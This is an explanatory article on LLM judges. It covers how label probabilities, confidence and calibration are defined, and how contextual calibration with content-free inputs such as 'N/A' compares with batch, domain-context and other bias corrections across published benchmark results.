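# Content-free inputs and contextual calibration of LLM judges: what confidence and calibration metrics measure and where they mislead

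## What does an LLM judge output, and what do "confidence" and "calibration" mean for it?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, either by scoring it or by choosing the better of two candidates. Researchers and companies use such judges to compare chatbots, rank summarisation systems and annotate large datasets, mostly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Judges also make mistakes, so users normally check their verdicts against human ones. A cheaper check needs no human labels and uses only the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible answers.

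### From prompt to label probabilities

In pairwise judging the model sees two candidates and names the better one. The prompt below follows the layout that Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, used for summaries, with a shortened question:

```
Source text: [the article]
Summary A: [one summary]
Summary B: [another summary]
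Question: Which summary is more coherent? Reply with A or B only.
Answer:
```

In pointwise judging the model sees one candidate and gives it a score. This is a condensed version of the coherence prompt from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*:

```
Rate the summary for coherence, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).
Article: [the article]
Summary: [the summary]
Coherence:
```

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Both prompts stop where the verdict belongs, so the model's next-token probabilities include one for "A" and one for "B", with the rest spread over other tokens. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) discards the rest and divides each label's probability by the sum of the two. If "A" gets 0.54, "B" gets 0.18 and the remaining 0.28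 goes to words like "The" or "Both", the renormalised probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the verdict is A. Tokenizers often have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front, so *ReGround* (2026), which has a model judge whether a passage helps to answer a reviewer's comment, strips the spaces before matching tokens to labels.

Pointwise judging works the same way, with five label tokens instead of two. The final score can be either the most likely score or the average of all five weighted by their probabilities. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 for the scores 1 to 5, the most likely score is 3 and the weighted average is 3.2. Liu and colleagues used the weighted average because one digit, often 3, tends to dominate the scores, so many texts tie. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so they sampled twenty answers per text and estimated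 the probabilities from the counts.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested only open-weight judges of 8 billion parameters or fewer because, they say, the interfaces to frontier models do not expose these numbers. They also found a problem with the renormalising step. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the most likely first token of three Qwen3 judges was not a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini the figure was under 3%. On the pairs where the judge had not committed, they forced a choice between the two label tokens. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 89.7% of those forced verdicts, against 47.5% when the judge could write freely and the researchers parsed its conclusion. Nearly all of the reversals came from the judge picking whichever answer stood first. Accuracy hardly changed, moving by less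 than a point in seven of ten conditions. Forcing a choice therefore does little harm when only the verdicts matter, but it does more when someone uses the label probabilities to audit the judge.

### Log-odds, shift and scale

The log-odds of an item are log p(A) minus log p(B). For probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, that is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Positive values favour A, negative values favour B, and zero is an even split. Renormalising divides both probabilities by the same number, so it doesn't change the log-odds.

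A simple model of a judge is

log-odds = scale × signal + shift

The signal is the judge's evidence that the text in slot A is better than the text in slot B. It differs from item to item and changes sign when the two texts swap slots. The scale is a positive number that multiplies the signal on every item. The shift is a constant lean towards one label, whatever the texts contain. A real judge's lean can vary with the material, but researchers do fit models of this form. *DIAL* (2026) gives every candidate a quality score and every judge a separate order effect, then ranks the candidates on the quality scores alone.

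Take one pair with a signal of 0.5, slightly in favour of A:

| Scale | Shift | Log-odds | p(A) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | A |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | A |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.43 | B |
| 4 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.77 | A |

Quadrupling the scale makes the judge look far more certain but doesn't change the verdict. A shift of −0.8 reverses the verdict at the original scale but not at the larger one, because a shift can reverse a verdict only when scale times signal is smaller in magnitude than the shift. In practice, shifts therefore change the verdict only on close calls.

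A known shift is easy to undo. Liusie and colleagues multiply p(A) by a weight and renormalise, which adds the weight's logarithm to every item's log-odds. A weight of 2.23 adds 0.8 and changes the third row's verdict back to A. Lowering the threshold for an A verdict from 0.5 to 0.31 gives the same verdicts. They set the weight so that the judge picks each position in half of the comparisons, which requires no human labels.

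An experiment in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a shift can reduce accuracy. GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and with one prompt it called far too many of them positive. Raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68, a correction of about 0.75 in log-odds, brought accuracy to 94%. The model had put the reviews in nearly the right order and only its zero point was off, so no change of scale would have helped.

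Current judges differ widely in their shift. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted a position term to three judges comparing summaries, where a more negative value means a stronger lean towards the summary shown second. The term was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Confidence, and two things called calibration

A judge's confidence on an item is the distance of its label probabilities from an even split, so a probability of 0.88 indicates more confidence than 0.62. The formula above suggests why this number is hard to interpret: high confidence can come from an easy item, a large scale or a large shift.

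Confidence in this sense also differs from what a model writes when asked how sure it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 models on general classification tasks, and the average correlation on individual items was only 0.135.

"Calibration" has two established meanings here. One is zeroing a measuring instrument, such as a kitchen scale that reads 40 grams when empty. Zhao and colleagues use this meaning in contextual calibration, which gives the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and corrects the label probabilities so that this input would favour no label. In a footnote they compare the procedure to zeroing a voltmeter or a weighing scale, and they state that its goal is distinct from statistical calibration.

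Statistical calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Suppose a judge gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 pairs and is right on 70 of them. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. (Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages such gaps over bands of confidence.)

A judge can pass either test and fail the other. A judge with zero shift and too large a scale is properly zeroed but overconfident. Conversely, suppose the better text is in slot A in 70% of a dataset's pairs, and a judge returns 0.7 for A on every pair regardless of the texts. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it would fail any test of its zero point. Dividing all log-odds by a constant can correct overconfidence, but it never changes a verdict, so accuracy stays the same. Removing a shift can change verdicts, which may raise or lower accuracy.

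Authors also use "calibration" more loosely. *ReGround* describes its renormalised probability as "calibrated", although renormalising neither corrects a judge's bias on content-free inputs nor compares its output with the truth. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a calibration dataset is a set of human-labelled items used to estimate how often the judge errs and correct the final score.

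*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "dark current", the current a light sensor produces in darkness, to describe a judge's preference for one of two identical answers. Two Qwen judges showed no such preference on 102 items. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also used identical answers and tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None leaned toward one answer by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both experiments let the judge declare a tie, which is the obvious response to two copies of the same text, so these results don't rule out a lean when the texts differ and the judge must pick A or B.

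### Measuring agreement with humans

Accuracy, or percentage agreement, is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret, but it can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. If the human finds that only 10 of 100 answers meet a criterion, a judge that always returns "not met" is 90% accurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, and divides by the most that chance leaves to be gained:

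kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give an example with 100 items. The human marks 50 as "met", the judge marks 60, and they agree on 70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. A judge that always returns "not met" gets a kappa of zero. The paper also proves that kappa is lower than the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts whenever the judge uses a label more or less often than the human does, though the difference in this example is small (0.400 against 0.408).

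Published accuracy and kappa figures can differ widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert votes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time. Chance correction probably does not explain the whole gap. With two equally common labels, 84.9% accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.70, and the accuracy figure leaves out the items that humans called ties.

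The usual measure for scores and rankings is Spearman correlation, which replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the judge's order matches the humans', and 0 means the two are unrelated. If humans give four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the Spearman correlation is 1 even though none of the scores match. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports the absolute size of the errors alongside the correlations because a judge can be uniformly too strict and still correlate well. A constant offset therefore doesn't change a pointwise judge's Spearman correlation, but a shift in a pairwise judge overturns individual verdicts and can scramble a ranking built from them.

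Five datasets supply most of the human or reference labels:

- SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, which people rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- News Room also contains news summaries, with ratings for coherence, relevance, informativeness and fluency.
- HANNA is a collection of short stories by people and by story-generating models, with human ratings on six criteria such as coherence and surprise.
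- TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each, rated for qualities such as naturalness and engagingness.
- JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so agreement there means being right and has little to do with taste.

That last difference can greatly change a judge's rank. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of their 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

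### Why anyone would do without human labels

All of these measures need labels, and collecting them is the most laborious part of checking a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, used 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions. A labelled set can be reused to check another judge, but a new task or criterion needs new labels. A judge's good results elsewhere can't replace them, as Llama 3.3 70B's drop in performance between two benchmarks suggests. Usami and colleagues go further and treat any change of model, prompt template, rubric or output parser as creating a new judge that needs its own check.

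Unlabelled data is plentiful by comparison. Zhou and colleagues searched many wordings of a judging instruction for the best one to use with two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. They scored each wording by how evenly the judge's verdicts split between A and B. On SummEval, they used 2,400 comparisons per wording, all drawn from summaries of ten articles and none labelled by a person.

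## How does contextual calibration use a content-free input?

Zhao and colleagues developed contextual calibration because the accuracy of few-shot prompting, in which the prompt shows a model a handful of labelled examples before the item it has to classify, can depend heavily on the order of those examples. They drew ten sets of four examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and tried every order of each set on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With one two-example prompt, swapping the examples lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

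### Where the bias comes from

They traced these swings to three tendencies. Majority label bias is a preference for answers that are common among the examples. On a fact-completion task with four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt. When most of the examples were positive but the last one was negative, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the reviews negative. Common token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in the training text. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the frequency of a topic's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it.

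The order effect persists in current models. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was given 25 labelled examples and asked to rate 200 film-review sentences on a five-point scale. Reordering the examples changed the rating on 10% to 33% of the sentences, depending on the model.

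The other two explanations have held up less well. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, varied the balance of eight-example prompts on 197 two-label tasks. Imbalance made little difference unless the rarer label had at most one example. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied cases in which a model gives the same one of two label words whatever the input. The model favored the more frequent word in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance, so word frequency didn't explain the preference. In 28 of 37 cases, the preference was already visible when the prompt contained only an empty answer slot.

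A judge prompt usually contains no labelled examples, so the first two biases don't arise in it. A preference for certain label words can.

### The procedure

According to Zhao and colleagues, the three biases typically add up to a simple shift in the label probabilities. Finding the 0.68 threshold that rescued GPT-3's film-review verdicts took labelled reviews. Contextual calibration tries to estimate the correction from the prompt alone. The examples stay where they are, and a string without content takes the place of the review:

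```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: N/A
Sentiment:
```

"N/A" is neither praise nor criticism, so an unbiased model should give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Put "N/A" in the slot and read the renormalised probability of each label. Repeat this with an empty string and with the word MASK in square brackets.
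2. Average the three sets of probabilities.
3. Build a diagonal matrix W from the inverses of these averages, and set a second set of parameters, b, to zero.
4. For each real item, compute Wp + b, where p is the list of label probabilities, and choose the label with the largest result.

Multiplying by a diagonal matrix just multiplies each label's probability by its own number, so the last two steps amount to dividing each label's probability by its content-free probability. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes the rule this way and presents two later methods as changes to the denominator. The cost is three extra model calls per prompt, however many items follow. A new set of examples, a new order or a new format requires a new measurement, because the bias depends on all of them. (The same content-free probabilities are the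 basis of context-free confidence, one of the label-free metrics.)

### A worked example

Without averaging, the 61.8% figure for "N/A" gives weights of 1/0.618 = 1.618 for Positive and 1/0.382 = 2.618 for Negative.

| Input | p(Positive) | Positive score | Negative score | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Positive | tie |
| Review 1 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.92 | Positive | Positive |
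| Review 2 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.10 | Positive | Negative |
| Review 3 | 0.99 | 1.60 | 0.03 | Positive | Positive |

The threshold for a Positive verdict has moved from 50% to 61.8%. In log-odds, the division becomes a subtraction:

log(p(Positive) / 0.618) − log(p(Negative) / 0.382) = log-odds − log(0.618 / 0.382) = log-odds − 0.48

Guo and Yuan use this form, in which the model answers Positive whenever an item's log-odds exceed those of the content-free input. Contextual calibration subtracts the same 0.48 from every item's log-odds. This removes a shift but doesn't change the scale, so it can't correct overconfidence.

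The same arithmetic applies to a pairwise judge. If the slots for the source text and both summaries contain "N/A" and the judge gives A a probability of 0.31, A's content-free log-odds are −0.80, and the correction multiplies A's probability by 2.23 relative to B's. Contextual calibration takes this weight from one empty comparison, whereas Liusie, Manakul and Gales get theirs by balancing the verdicts on real comparisons.

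Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the content-free probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two labels, both methods put the threshold at 61.8%, so they give identical verdicts. The verdicts can differ when there are three or more labels, as on a five-point scale. Division was more accurate on classification tasks, and subtraction was more accurate on tasks where the model generates free text.

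### Why the output is not a confidence

The adjusted scores don't add up to 1, so anyone who wants probabilities has to convert them. The paper uses softmax(Wp + b), which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. Plain renormalisation, which divides each score by the sum of the scores, gives the same top label but different probabilities. For the review at 99%, renormalisation gives 0.98 and softmax gives 0.83.

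The gap arises because softmax normally takes logits, the unbounded scores that a model converts into probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned only probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues applied softmax to those. In this example, softmax can never give Positive more than 0.83 or Negative more than 0.93, however clear the review. Softmax also changes the scores when there is no bias to remove. If "N/A" scored exactly 0.50, a review that scored 0.99 would come out at 0.88.

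None of this affects a judge that reports only its top label, but it does affect one that reports a probability-weighted average. With an even content-free distribution, softmax would change the average in the previous section's five-point example from 3.2 to 3.14, while plain renormalisation would leave it unchanged. Neither version uses information about how often the model is right, so neither 0.98 nor 0.83 should be read as a statistical confidence.

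### Results on GPT-3 and GPT-2

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six classification datasets, one fact-retrieval dataset and four tasks that involve extracting a phrase from a sentence. They used three sizes of GPT-3 (2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Prompts contained zero, one, four or eight examples, and they averaged the few-shot results over five random sets of examples. These are some of the classification results:

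| Dataset and task | Model | Examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, 4 news topics | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| DBPedia, 14 topics | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| SST-2, sentiment | GPT-3 2.7B | 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |
| SST-2, sentiment | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another | GPT-3 175B | 0 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another | GPT-3 175B | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
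| CB, same question with three answers | GPT-3 2.7B | 1 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| CB, same question with three answers | GPT-2 | 0 | 44.6 | 17.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 30.0 points, is the AGNews result in the first row, although the DBPedia gain is larger. Across the 48 classification comparisons on GPT-3, accuracy rose in 43, stayed the same in one and fell by at most one point in four. The method also made accuracy less dependent on the choice of examples. On AGNews with four examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across example sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3 for the largest model.

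Two patterns in these numbers matter for judges. The gains were small where the model was already good, as with the 175-billion-parameter model on SST-2. Most of the failures were on RTE and CB, the two datasets that require comparing two texts, as a pairwise judge does. GPT-2 lost accuracy on both with zero or one example, and the fall from 44.6% to 17.9% left it well below chance for three answers. A possible reason is that two copies of "N/A" match each other, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that such a match can itself push a model towards one answer.

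To see how much more accurate the method could be, Zhao and colleagues also used labelled data from AGNews to find the best possible diagonal W. Contextual calibration came close to this "oracle" in accuracy without using any labels. AGNews is a favourable test, however, because they had chosen their average of three content-free inputs because it did best there, then reused it everywhere else.

The choice of content-free input makes a difference too. They compared nine options, using one example for SST-2 and none for AGNews:

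| Content-free input | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| gibberish, first string | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| average of "N/A", MASK and the empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| gibberish, second string | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| MASK in square brackets | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| none (uncalibrated) | 66.5 | 48.5 |

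Every option beat the uncalibrated model, so the paper concludes that many good choices exist. But the SST-2 results span more than ten points, and "the man." came first on SST-2 and seventh on AGNews. Someone without labelled data could not have known that "the" was a poor choice.

### Two assumptions

In the simple model of a judge from the previous section, log-odds = scale × signal + shift. If a content-free input has a signal of zero, its log-odds equal the shift, and subtracting them from every item removes the shift exactly. Contextual calibration therefore assumes that the same bias affects the model's responses to "N/A" and to real items. The spread in the table above is a reason to doubt this assumption, because if it held, all content-free inputs should give the same correction.

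Guo and Yuan's experiments test this assumption more directly, using 38 combinations of model and label words in which the model gave nearly every input the same label. In all 38, the content-free inputs also leaned towards that label, so the correction had the right sign, but it was usually too small. Contextual calibration restored a reasonable balance in only nine combinations. It fixed none of the 18 in which the content-free log-odds were less than 55% of the average log-odds on real items. Subtracting the average log-odds of the real items instead, as *Batch Calibration* proposes, restored the balance in every case, so a constant shift of the right size was enough. Comparing the content-free log-odds with the average on real items needs no human labels, so a user can do it before deciding whether to trust the correction.

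The second assumption, as described in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a content-free input should ideally give every label the same probability. This is reasonable for a pairwise judge if the user randomises the order of the candidates, since the better text is then equally likely to be in either slot.

Contextual calibration is harder to defend when some labels really are more common. Suppose only 10% of answers meet a criterion, and a judge reasonably gives "met" a probability of 0.10 on a content-free input. Contextual calibration treats this as a bias and adds 2.2 to the log-odds of "met" on every answer, so an answer the judge had put at 0.30 rises to 0.79 and passes. Rating scales have the same problem. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset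 of chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and found that each score was more common than the one below it. Correcting a judge towards equal use of all five scores would move it away from how people rated these answers.

### Instruction-tuned models

The 2021 results come from base models, which have only learned to continue text. Most LLM judges today are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests, and contextual calibration has done much worse on such models.

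*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested contextual calibration on three datasets of tweets, with task instructions in the prompt. Calibration raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here averaged over the labels) from 47.7 to 54.6 for the original GPT-3, but lowered it from 64.1 to 56.7 for text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned version. This was a hard test, because the paper deliberately used datasets whose subject matter biases the model in a way that the content-free input "N/A" can't reveal.

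Reif and Schwartz ran much broader experiments, covering 279 tasks and ten models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. Contextual calibration brought little or no improvement overall. It could lower the performance of instruction-tuned models, and it made their label bias substantially worse. Reif and Schwartz suggest that placeholder strings are unlike anything these models see during instruction tuning, so a model's response to them is a poor guide to its response to a normal request. Their own method instead estimates the bias from the examples in the prompt, hiding each example's label in turn. With eight or more examples, it clearly improved the same instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with their explanation.

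Studies from 2026 mostly agree, though all of them tried contextual calibration only on models of 22 billion parameters or fewer:

- Llama-3-8B-Instruct got stuck on one label with 12 of the word pairs that Guo and Yuan scored, and contextual calibration fixed six of them.
- Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, had two models classify excerpts from computer logs as normal or anomalous. Half the excerpts were anomalous, but in 11 of 24 configurations the model called fewer than 15% or more than 85% of them so. Contextual calibration reduced the count to 10, and two of those were configurations that had been fine before.
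- On Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points across five datasets. They also reversed the order of the numbered labels, and the share of answers that changed as a result rose by 3.3 points.

Those are classification tasks. Asato and colleagues tested actual judges, five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that scored texts on a numerical scale, and their results are more favourable. Contextual calibration raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores on all four of their tasks. For the coherence of SummEval summaries, it went from 0.34 to 0.37. (Reweighting the labels moves each text's weighted average by a different amount, so the order can change.)

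Results varied considerably around the averages. The correlation fell in 6 of the 20 combinations of judge and task, and the judges that started out poorly improved the most. When rating sentence similarity, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.32, still far below the other four judges' uncorrected correlations.

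## When is a content-free input not neutral?

Contextual calibration removes a judge's shift exactly only if the content-free input has a signal of zero. Otherwise, the correction subtracts that signal along with the shift:

```
corrected log-odds = (scale × signal + shift) − (scale × content-free signal + shift)
                   = scale × signal − scale × content-free signal
```

The original shift disappears, but every item picks up a new one, opposite in direction to whatever the model read into "N/A".

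### Two slots that match

In *Batch Calibration*, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S model on the QNLI dataset from 81.2% to 56.9%, not far above guessing. Each QNLI example pairs a question with a sentence, and the model has to decide whether the sentence answers the question ("entailment") or not. The paper suggests that putting "N/A" in both slots makes the sentence identical to the question, and that this match makes the model more likely to predict "entailment".

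Suppose a model has no shift toward either label on QNLI but gives the "N/A" pair a 0.82 probability of entailment. The correction then subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of entailment on every real pair. If the model gave a probability of 0.75 to a sentence that does answer its question, the correction lowers it to 0.40, and the sentence gets the wrong label.

The cause of the accuracy loss is less clear than the loss itself. The paper proposes the match as a hypothesis, but it also describes the corrected predictions as leaning towards entailment, when dividing by an inflated entailment probability should push them away from it. Contextual calibration also doesn't always reduce accuracy. On the larger PaLM 2-L, it raised QNLI accuracy from 64.7% to 69.7%.

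A pairwise judging prompt has the same structure, since it contains several texts and asks how they compare. With "N/A" in every slot, the two summaries are identical to each other and to the article. This match doesn't favour either label, unlike the match in QNLI. The signal changes sign when the two texts swap slots, but swapping two copies of "N/A" changes nothing, so the signal must be zero. It is still doubtful whether a pairwise judge's shift on "N/A" equals its shift on real texts.

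The QNLI problem carries over more directly to some pointwise judges. If a judge rates how consistent a summary is with its article, and both slots contain "N/A", a high score is arguably the right answer. Contextual calibration would treat that score as bias and mark down every real summary.

### Other ways to estimate the prior

Three later methods keep the rule of dividing each label's probability by a prior, but they estimate the prior from other inputs:

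```
Contextual calibration:      prior(label) = p(label | "N/A")
Domain-context calibration:  prior(label) = mean of p(label | random words from the dataset)
Generative calibration:      prior(label) = mean of p(label | item written by the model)
Batch calibration:           log prior(label) = mean of log p(label | real item)
```

Fei and colleagues developed **domain-context calibration** after finding that the subject matter of a dataset can push a model towards a label. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, random English words and asked whether the text was hateful or neutral. The model had no preference. When they drew the random words from a dataset of tweets about hate speech, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. "N/A" can't reveal this kind of bias because it contains none of the dataset's vocabulary.

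Their method builds a string of random words as long as the average text, records the model's label probabilities for it, and averages these over 20 such strings. Longer strings worked better for the longest texts in their datasets, and shorter strings for the shortest. They also found that "N/A" isn't neutral on sentiment tasks. Dividing by the label probabilities for "N/A" left GPT-J biased towards "positive". A longer run of "N/A" made this worse, but the same number of random English words did not.

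The choice of content-free input can make a large difference. On three tweet datasets with no labelled examples in the prompt, which is how most judges work, GPT-J's F1 score was 56.0 without correction, 30.9 when corrected with "N/A" and 65.9 when corrected with random in-domain words. For text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned model whose performance "N/A" had reduced, random in-domain words raised the score from 64.1 to 68.1.

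Random words are less suitable as content-free inputs when the task involves pairs of texts. Calibrating with them lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on QNLI to 65.6%. *Batch Calibration* suggests that the model may infer spurious relations between two scrambled strings.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) objects that nobody had verified that strings like "N/A" are free of content, and that such strings rarely appear in training data. Reif and Schwartz later made the second objection too. The paper's method has the model generate the inputs instead. Given a few labelled film reviews, the model writes a new review and then labels it. The prior is the average of the label probabilities over 100 such reviews. In the paper's illustration, the average probability of "positive" is 0.96, so a real review needs a probability above 0.96 to count as positive.

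The justification for the method is that the model ranks real reviews well even when it labels them poorly. With GPT2-XL and four examples, a positive review typically had over a 95% chance of ranking above a negative one, while the F1 score hardly reached 0.8. Across 12 classification tasks and 12 models of up to 33 billion parameters, the method beat earlier calibration methods by as much as 9 F1 points. However, the method would be awkward to use with a judge, because judge prompts seldom contain examples to imitate, and each invented item would need a source text and two candidates.

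**Batch calibration.** This method uses the real items themselves. It needs no extra model calls, and about ten unlabelled items were enough for strong results. Averaging the simple model over a batch shows what it assumes:

average log-odds = scale × average signal + shift

The average equals the shift only if the signals cancel out. If a developer always puts a new system's answers in slot A and a weaker system's in slot B, the average signal is positive, and the correction removes part of the new system's real lead. Randomising the order avoids this, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning with Human Judgement*.

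*Batch Calibration* compared three of these methods on 13 classification tasks, 12 of which involve more than one text. The prompts contained one labelled example per class. These are some of the accuracies:

| Dataset and task | Model | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Random in-domain words | Average of real items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | PaLM 2-S | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| QNLI, does the sentence answer the question | PaLM 2-S | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
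| CB, does one text imply another | PaLM 2-S | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 |
| QQP, do two questions mean the same | PaLM 2-S | 63.9 | 65.6 | 53.9 | 71.5 |
| QQP, do two questions mean the same | PaLM 2-L | 82.6 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

Calibrating with "N/A" lowered accuracy on nine of the 13 tasks with PaLM 2-S and on four with PaLM 2-L. Averaging over real items lowered accuracy on none of the tasks with PaLM 2-S and on three with PaLM 2-L. These results come from the paper that proposed averaging, but Guo and Yuan's later experiments on stuck labels also favoured it over "N/A".

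### Tests on pairwise judges

The most direct test on judges is in *CalibraEval*, where Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) had six models choose between two answers on the benchmarks MT-Bench, RewardBench and PreferenceBench. They replaced both answers with "N/A" for contextual calibration and with random words from the benchmark for domain-context calibration.

They also tried PriDe, which estimates the prior from real pairs in several arrangements. This should work because, in the simple model, a pair's log-odds are scale × signal + shift in one order and −scale × signal + shift in the other, so their average is exactly the shift. Unlike batch calibration, PriDe doesn't require the better answer to be in each slot equally often.

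The table gives each judge's accuracy, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Judge | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Random in-domain words | Rearranged real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.1 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.8 | 65.6 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen-72B | 86.2 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 87.3 |

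Calibrating with "N/A" lowered accuracy for five of the six judges and left the sixth unchanged. It also made all six less consistent when the answers or their labels were swapped. For Qwen-14B, the kappa between its own verdicts fell from 0.29 to 0.11. Some individual benchmarks were exceptions. On MT-Bench, for example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.1%. Calibrating with random words helped two of the smaller judges but harmed the two strongest. Rearranged real pairs gave the weaker judges modest gains but barely changed the results for Qwen-72B and GPT-4o, which had little bias to remove.

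These judges are now old, and few studies from 2025 or 2026 have applied a content-free correction to newer ones. Asato and colleagues did so for small pointwise judges, with the modest average gains described earlier. The closest other use is in multiple-choice testing, where *SCOPE* (2025) uses a null prompt to measure a model's preference for each answer position, then puts the correct answer more often in the positions the model avoids. If a model picks the first of two positions 80% of the time on the null prompt, *SCOPE* puts the correct answer there 20% of the time. If that model ignored the real questions and kept the same preference, it would score 32%, instead of the 50% it would score with correct answers split evenly between the positions.

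Recent work on judges mostly estimates bias from real items. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates a position effect from real comparisons, along with each evaluated model's ability and each judge's affinity for particular models. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines judges that choose a score from a list, and uses a balanced design to measure how much an option's place in the list affects the choice. Telling the judges to ignore the order barely changed the bias (0.373 against 0.377). Adding two worked reference points reduced it to 0.249, but it remained statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

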